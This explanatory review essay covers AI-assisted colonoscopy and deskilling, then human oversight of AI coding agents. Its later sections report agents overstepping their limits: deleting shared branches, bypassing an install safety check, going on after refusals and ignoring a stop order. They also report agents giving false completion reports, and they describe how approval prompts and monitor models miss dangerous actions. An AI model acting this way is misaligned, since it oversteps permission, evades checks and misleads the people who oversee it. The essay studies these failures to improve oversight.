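Switching the AI on and off by date helps make the two groups in the second period comparable, but it doesn't help with the comparison that matters here, between unaided colonoscopies in the first and second periods. Zhou adds that it is unclear from the paper whether the patients who had colonoscopies without AI were chosen purely at random. If a clinic booked certain kinds of patient on certain days, even the two groups in the second period could differ.

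The result with the AI on is a further reason for doubt. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, an analysis of 48 randomised trials, estimates that the product used in Poland raises detection by 26% in relative terms. If nothing else had changed, the Polish doctors should have found adenomas in about 36% of patients with its help, but they found them in 25%, no better than before they had it. Losing unaided skill would not explain this unless the doctors also searched less carefully with the AI on. Patients with fewer adenomas, or rushed examinations, would lower detection both with and without the AI.

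About two-thirds of the shortfall came from the five women among the 19 doctors, whose combined rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The other 14 doctors' combined rate dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be chance. Groups with unusually high results tend to move back towards the average whatever happens to them.

Even if the AI caused the fall, lack of practice is an unlikely reason, because the doctors did nearly as many unaided colonoscopies in the second period as in the first. Osmani doubted that people with so much experience could lose a skill in three months and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which viewers' eyes travelled less across the screen when AI was marking growths. A doctor used to waiting for the AI to mark growths may search less on days without it. That would be closer to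 complacency than to deskilling, and it might wear off quickly. Romańczyk told Science in Poland that the team could not check for recovery because the mix of patients changed again.

In a letter about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the finding but object to treating it as a reason to give up AI. They think doctors may be moving their attention from spotting growths to other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel lining. Replying to this and other letters, the Polish team wrote that it had designed the study to generate hypotheses and that the field now needed trials.

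Such a trial should randomly assign doctors, rather than patients, to work with or without AI for several months. Every doctor would then examine similar patients unaided, while researchers timed the inspections. The trial would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. In practice it would need more, because results from the same doctor tend to be similar. Budzyń and colleagues suggest a crossover, in which the groups later swap. This design needs fewer doctors, but it works badly if the loss of skill is permanent, because doctors who had AI first would carry that loss into their second period.

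### Follow-up in Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They used a slightly different measure, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

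| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from about 23%, which would be a fall, to about 31%, which would be a rise. A lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate therefore looks unlikely, though a smaller one is possible. The less experienced doctors are harder to judge because their final phase came on average 17 months after their first, and ordinary learning over that time could have hidden a loss.

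Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided detection fell, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. They suggest that the effect may be temporary. A Japanese study fits this explanation less well. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, put AI in half of one hospital's examination rooms for three years, so doctors there apparently kept moving between aided and unaided work, as in Poland. Their unaided detection did not decline, and doctors who had started with high rates improved. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that the study covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies. The study was not randomised, and doctors can improve over three years for many reasons.

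Given these studies, a lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors seems less likely. A temporary change in how doctors search is still possible, but so far only the Polish data suggest one.

### When a hospital gains or loses

Doctors usually detect adenomas in more patients when they use AI. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. Budzyń and colleagues warn that such trials may exaggerate the benefit. If using AI makes doctors worse at detection without it, the colonoscopies done without AI are an unfairly weak comparison.

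A study of US veterans' hospitals avoids that problem because its comparison hospitals did not have the AI. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 facilities that received it and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the 97 that did not, a net gain of 4.9 percentage points.

Suppose AI raises a hospital's detection rate by G points when it is on, and using it costs L points when it is off, both measured against the rate before the hospital had it. If the AI is on for a share a of colonoscopies,

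overall change = aG − (1 − a)L,

and the hospital breaks even when a = L ÷ (G + L). The table takes the Polish loss of six points at face value.

| Source of the gain | G | AI must be on for more than |
|---|---|---|
| 44 trials, as reported | 8.0 | 43% of colonoscopies |
| Veterans' hospitals | 4.9 | 55% |
| 44 trials, if their unaided rates were six points too low | 2.0 | 75% |
| Polish centres | −3.1 | Never breaks even |

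Based on the veterans' figures, a hospital that used AI for 95% of its colonoscopies would gain more than four points overall, even if the Polish loss were real. The loss would still matter if the AI broke down or a doctor moved to a hospital without it. It could also matter with the AI on, for growths that the software tends to miss. With AI, the veterans' hospitals did not find more sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also become cancer.

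Some hospitals may gain little from AI. In *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, a German randomised trial, AI did not help highly experienced doctors find more adenomas, so any skill they lost by using it would be a net loss. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, a Montreal study, reports that the detection rate with AI was 49.9% in a doctor's first three procedures of the day and 39.9% in later ones. The rate without AI stayed near 40% all day, so the benefit was gone by the fourth patient, perhaps because doctors tired of the alerts, as nurses do with alarms.

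Detection is also only a means of preventing cancer. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that many of the extra growths found with AI are tiny, that doctors using AI remove 11% to 39% more harmless growths, and that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI leads to fewer cancers. HMP Global Learning Network describes a study in which 0.11% of patients developed bowel cancer 6 to 36 months after a colonoscopy in the AI era, compared with 0.21% earlier. The result is encouraging, but the study compares two periods, which is also the main weakness of the Polish study.

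### Skills that learners never acquire

The Polish doctors had learned to search a bowel long before they had AI. A trainee who uses AI from the start may never learn to search well without it. A before-and-after study would not reveal this, because she would have no earlier detection rate without AI to compare with. An editorial described in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* warns that AI could hide such a gap in skill until the AI is no longer available.

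The closest medical evidence comes from the less experienced Norwegian doctors. They found more growths while using AI, but after it was removed they did no better than at the start, after adjusting for differences between patients. They seem to have learned little from the AI's boxes. All of them had done at least 100 colonoscopies beforehand, so the study cannot show what happens to a complete beginner.

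There is better evidence from programming. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an experiment from the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None had used it before, though more than half had been coding for at least seven years. They had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that kept counting while other functions ran and a program that retrieved records and handled missing ones. They were randomly assigned to work with or without an AI assistant, which could write correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI on debugging, reading code and the library's main concepts.

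The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent more than 30% of their time writing questions to the AI assistant. Results varied greatly depending on how people used the assistant.

| Use of the AI | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
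| Generated code, then asked about it | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 min | 65% |
| Handed over all the coding | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Relied on it more and more | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it fix errors again and again | 31 min | 24% |

Each of these groups contains only a few people, who chose their own approach. The more curious or capable programmers may have asked more questions and would have scored well anyway. The overall 17-point gap is more reliable because it comes from random assignment.

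The two groups differed most in debugging. PPC Land reports that programmers without AI ran into three times as many errors during the tasks, and Shen and Tamkin think these programmers learned by solving them. Bainbridge made a similar argument about plant operators. The gap in debugging is also a problem if programmers are expected to supervise coding agents, since much of that job is finding errors. However, the quiz came straight after the tasks, so it is unknown how much either group would have remembered a month later.

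Shen and Tamkin cite two other studies in which AI improved people's work without teaching them to do it, though the people in these studies did not lose skills they already had. Wu and colleagues found that AI help with writing tasks, such as performance reviews, did not improve people's work on the next task they did alone. Wiles and colleagues found that consultants without technical training could do data science with AI but could no longer do it once the AI was removed.

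### Unaided practice

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a US survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

The most common proposal is regular practice with the AI switched off. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend it but give no measured effect, and the existing studies offer conflicting hints. Unaided detection fell among the Polish doctors even though they had the AI off for 47% of their colonoscopies, but it did not fall among the Japanese doctors, who had a similar mixture. If the problem is habit, switching off the AI may not be enough. A clinic could also run the software on a recording afterwards and show the doctor what she had missed. Feedback of this kind reduces the vigilance decrement, and although its use here is a guess, it would be easy to test.

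Hospitals can also track detection rates with and without AI separately. Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, in *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, advise monitoring the detection rate before, during and after the introduction of AI. Such tracking works better for a department than for one doctor. If a doctor's true detection rate is 28%, the rate measured over 100 unaided colonoscopies will typically be between about 19% and 37%, so the hospital could not tell a six-point fall from chance variation.

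Mori and colleagues want trainees to gain basic competence in ordinary endoscopy before using any AI, which is sensible given the experiment on programmers. They found too little evidence to recommend whether AI should enter training at the start or later.

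## Approving the actions of AI coding agents

The AI assistant in Shen and Tamkin's experiment wrote code when programmers asked for it. An AI coding agent can do more because it is a language model connected to tools that let it read and edit files, run commands and use the internet. A developer might ask it to fix a bug in a login page, then leave it to change a dozen files and test the result.

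A developer can check a coding agent's work at several points. Many agents present a plan before they start. While an agent works, it may show an approval prompt, which asks the developer for permission before it acts, and it keeps a log of its actions and stated reasons. At the end, it writes a report on what it has done, and the developer can compare the old and new code line by line.

An approval prompt corresponds to level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, so an inattentive supervisor should only delay the work. That protection disappears if she approves prompts without reading them, which takes one keystroke. The prompts can also be very frequent. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the company's coding agent originally asked for approval by default before every file write and command.

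A plant operator knows what a normal temperature is, but someone reviewing a coding agent's actions has no such single standard, because an agent can write the same feature in many acceptable ways and nobody can list all the ways it might go wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's incident log. An agent asked to "clean up old branches" (separate versions of the code) tried to delete them from a shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer. Another agent failed a safety check while installing software and tried again with an option that skipped the check. Either command might look reasonable to a user who had forgotten exactly what they asked for.

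*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. Some developers also supervise several agents at once. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks in when he needs to. Unlike a nurse answering an alarm, the developer is usually the person who wanted the work done, so every refusal delays her own project.

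Approval prompts may give users too little information to judge an action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line. A command such as "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions to run without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt was too uninformative to judge. Some reports fell into both groups.

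### How often people approve

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company had reported 93% earlier in the year. It takes such rates as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

The rate alone does not prove this, because a perfectly careful reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were acceptable. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people will refuse when they have something substantial to consider. But a plan also contains more to disagree with, so the comparison does not show how many dangerous commands people approve.

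Users' settings are better evidence that people tire of prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. People presumably wouldn't take that risk if they found the prompts useful.

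*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, a summary of Anthropic's research on millions of interactions, reports that new users approve all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn is one stretch of the agent's work). They may have moved from checking each step to watching for trouble. But users who have switched off approval prompts can object during a task only by interrupting, so some of the increase in interruptions would occur even if experienced users were no more watchful.

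Interviews suggest that many developers don't watch coding agents closely. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, in the summer of 2025. The developers put their effort into setting limits, planning with the agent and reviewing the finished code, and rarely monitored an agent while it worked. This was reasonable for the many who split their projects into small tasks, because each task finished quickly and was easy to test, but it is less reasonable when an agent works alone for an hour.

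Developers who review code carefully don't seem to be more careful when approving actions. Of the developers in the survey who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant. Code review alone can miss a harmful action, such as sending a password to an outside server, because the harm may never appear in the code.

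Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents reported less caution than those who had not, with 70% often approving something without close review, compared with 43%. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many incidents they hear of and how much they approve. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported less careful approval than others for six of the seven types of action. These findings rely on developers' descriptions of their own habits, and the researchers did not intend the sample to be representative.

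A history of approvals is a poor guide to what a user wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A tool that learned from those approvals could grant permissions its user had never considered.

### Experiments with planted errors

So far, few controlled experiments have tested how well people catch an agent's errors, and most are small. Anthropic ran the largest, hiring 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. It also gave the same commands to auto mode, a Claude Code feature in which a second AI model decides whether to allow each action.

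| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode caught 89%. Together they would have caught 89.6%, so adding the testers to auto mode would have made almost no difference. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. They would have caught about 16 if their failures had been independent of auto mode's.

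The share of dangerous commands that testers rejected also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like the vigilance decrement, but Anthropic does not report how often testers rejected harmless commands, so it isn't clear whether they became worse at recognising danger or just more reluctant to reject any command.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer would. Anthropic also published the result to support its decision to make auto mode the default. Even so, the testers caught one in seven dangerous commands, so real users could do much better and still miss most of them.

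In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) examined the finished code instead. They interviewed 12 regular users of AI, then had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, an error that the automatic tests missed. The researchers had told participants that these tests covered only basic functions.

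In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example would not. The table shows how far participants got in the 71 cases with a silent defect.

| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the required tests | 65 |
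| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, for a total of 28, or 39%. Nearly everyone checked something, but many checks could not have exposed the defect, and five participants produced evidence of the defect but did not recognize it. In 34 of the 43 failures, participants rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

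People with stronger Python skills caught more defects, but those with more experience of agents did not, which is limited evidence that supervising agents depends on knowing the work itself. A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, though not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

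The interviews help to explain why people check so little. Some had cut back deliberately because a task was unimportant or they were in a hurry. One knew they weren't checking and called it a problem of discipline, not awareness. Others realized only afterwards that they had cut back, as when an AI cited an article that did not exist. Cutting back can be sensible, since checking takes time and a bug in a throwaway prototype may not matter. One participant in the experiment said the tasks had felt low-stakes, so participants might have checked more at work. The risk is that people misjudge the stakes or carry the habit into more important tasks.

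### When the agent's report is wrong

An agent's closing report is its own summary of its work. Like other AI-written summaries, it can leave things out or describe things that did not happen, and the supervisor may not have watched any of the work. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said they often encountered agents that reported work as finished when parts of it were missing or broken.

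In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a technology company to supervise an agent that operated a web browser. One of the tasks was to order a pizza. In one attempt, the agent recorded in its log that it had put three items in the shopping cart. The participant read this and believed it, although a glance at the cart would have shown that it contained only two.

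Results were worse on harder tasks. One such task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Even with a person supervising, 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer.

The researchers then tried several ways of presenting the agent's work. Participants found the fewest errors when shown a flowchart of its steps. People who accepted a wrong answer often did so because the agent had followed a reasonable process. A final study, also with 12 people, tested a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with this display but were not meaningfully more accurate overall, and when they missed an error, they were more confident in the answer. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

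These results suggest that a supervisor should look for evidence the agent did not write, such as the contents of the cart or the result of a test she chose herself. Auto mode applies the same principle. Its reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because Anthropic worried that a persuasive explanation could lead the model to approve a bad action. A human supervisor usually sees the agent's explanations along with its commands.

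### Does supervision wear out the supervisor?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, build on Bainbridge to argue that supervising agents damages the abilities it requires ("oversight degrades the overseer"). An agent produces more prompts and output than its supervisor can follow, so she tires and begins to rely on shortcuts. As she does less of the work herself, she loses the skill and judgement needed to question it. Companies may then treat her hurried approvals as a sign of success when they train the next agent, which would reward agents for being easy to approve.

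The evidence for these steps is uneven.

| Step | Evidence from agents | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Constant review wears down attention | Testers' falling catch rate, users' settings, developers' accounts | Alarm fatigue, vigilance experiments |
| Supervisors turn to shortcuts | Interviews and small experiments | Automation bias |
| Long use erodes skill | Mostly people's own accounts | Flying, medicine, writing with chatbots |
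| Training on careless approvals makes agents harder to supervise | None that the authors cite | Chatbots that flatter their users |

The first two steps are well supported, although fatigue within a session is a much smaller problem than permanent damage. Mackworth's volunteers recovered after half an hour's rest, and a developer probably does too. The claim about lost skill depends mainly on analogy. One interviewee in *Looks Fine to Me* felt their coding was "getting rusty", but the study did not measure this, and the evidence from pilots and doctors is mixed. The last step is a reasonable warning about how companies might train agents, and Mitchell and colleagues themselves call it a potential feedback loop.

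The paper discusses three opposing views, one of which is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. It counters that a search engine returns results for people to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. The programming experiment offers some support for adaptation. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their earlier results. They did not check more often, but their checks were better targeted. Most developers never get such clear feedback, so they may not improve in the same way.

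Mitchell and colleagues point out that explanations can be wrong, can increase unjustified trust, and still need an alert reader, so they only partly agree with the view that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The browser experiments support their caution, since the improved display saved time without clearly improving accuracy.

The last objection is that people will no longer need to supervise agents once they reliably do what users intend. The paper answers that nobody has demonstrated such reliability, and that training on users' ratings cannot guarantee it because people often prefer confident and agreeable answers. It also notes that different users want different things, so an agent that behaves well for one may overstep for another. This seems right for now, although a more reliable agent would still leave a supervisor fewer errors to catch.

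Fatigue can also make more review less safe. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who tires and found that sending every action for approval let through a greater number of dangerous actions than sending only some.

### Fewer prompts, better plans and warnings about permanent damage

The simplest remedy is to ask less often. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested three ways of handling permission on 113 people who did not work in software. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages. One group was asked to approve or deny every action. For another, an AI model allowed routine actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group set rules in advance, choosing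 "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, including spending money and deleting things.

| | Approve every action | AI model screens first | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Time spent supervising | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who wrote rules blocked the least. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most of the decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions when prompted. Fewer prompts evidently did not make them more careful. The screening model referred all seven excessive actions to the people in its group, but they still approved 46% of them.

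The results look worse than they are because Yan counted anything outside the request as excessive. For example, most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would consider helpful. The groups are also not perfectly comparable, since the later recruits all went into the group that wrote rules.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a model reviews the agent's actions, so the user no longer makes most of the decisions. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans in August 2026. If the model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed, and after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, control returns to the user. In an early test, the model wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the missed cases, it had recognised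 the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode was arguably a step backward for anyone who carefully reviewed every action, but the later experiment suggests that few people do. Data from real use also suggest this, though less reliably, because users had chosen their own mode and an AI model graded the harm. Among sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

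A plan is easier to review than a stream of commands because it is short and comes before any damage. Reviewing it also addresses the errors developers most often step in to correct. In the survey, 65% of respondents had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task and 54% because it chose a poor approach, compared with 34% because it was about to run a risky command. But an agent can depart from a good plan or make a mistake while following it. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers still relied heavily on the plan as a faithful account of the agent's work when they reviewed the result.

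Warnings about irreversible steps cover some of what a plan misses. Of the developers surveyed, 65% wanted the agent to stop before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code. Such warnings would be rarer than ordinary prompts and more likely to matter, which should make people take them more seriously, as with hospital alarms. They should also state the consequences, because "this will permanently delete 214 files" is much easier to judge than the command that does it. *Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests that prompts show whether the user could undo the action.

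Some actions cannot be undone even though they change nothing on the user's computer. If an agent posts confidential code on a public site, for example, deleting the post may not help. The software therefore has to check where data is going as well as what the agent deletes, and auto mode now has rules for this.

Refusing an agent's request does not always stop it. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* turned down several requests, but the agent continued by another route. Yan cites a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, then saw it delete messages from her inbox and ignore her instruction to stop. An instruction to an agent is closer to a soft block than a hard one. For actions that should never happen, it is safer to deny the agent access, for instance by running it in a sandbox, an isolated area it cannot leave. Sandboxes take effort to maintain, and an agent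 that needs the internet or a shared server has to reach outside them.

These measures work best together. A developer could review the plan, let the agent work freely inside a sandbox, and approve only the steps that are hard to undo. She would then have perhaps a handful of decisions to make a day, and time to think about each.

Organisations could also test their reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's output, as airports do with test images in luggage scans. Anthropic's experiment shows that this is practical, since it changed only the text of a prompt and put nothing at risk. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could misuse the results to judge staff. They also recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, and giving the review to someone who does not benefit from approving the work. This last measure would help with the developer's impatience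 to see her own project finished.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, remain alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, and intervene. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output.

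One objection to rules of this kind is that they barely address whether people can realistically do all this at each decision. An approval prompt gives the user the power to intervene, but the testers had that power and still approved 86% of dangerous commands. A company could better show that its oversight is effective by measuring how many planted errors its reviewers catch.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will not cover most coding agents. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes areas such as hiring, credit and critical infrastructure, but not ordinary software development. As passed in 2024, the Act set 2 August 2026 as the date the article would begin to apply to the listed uses. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices.
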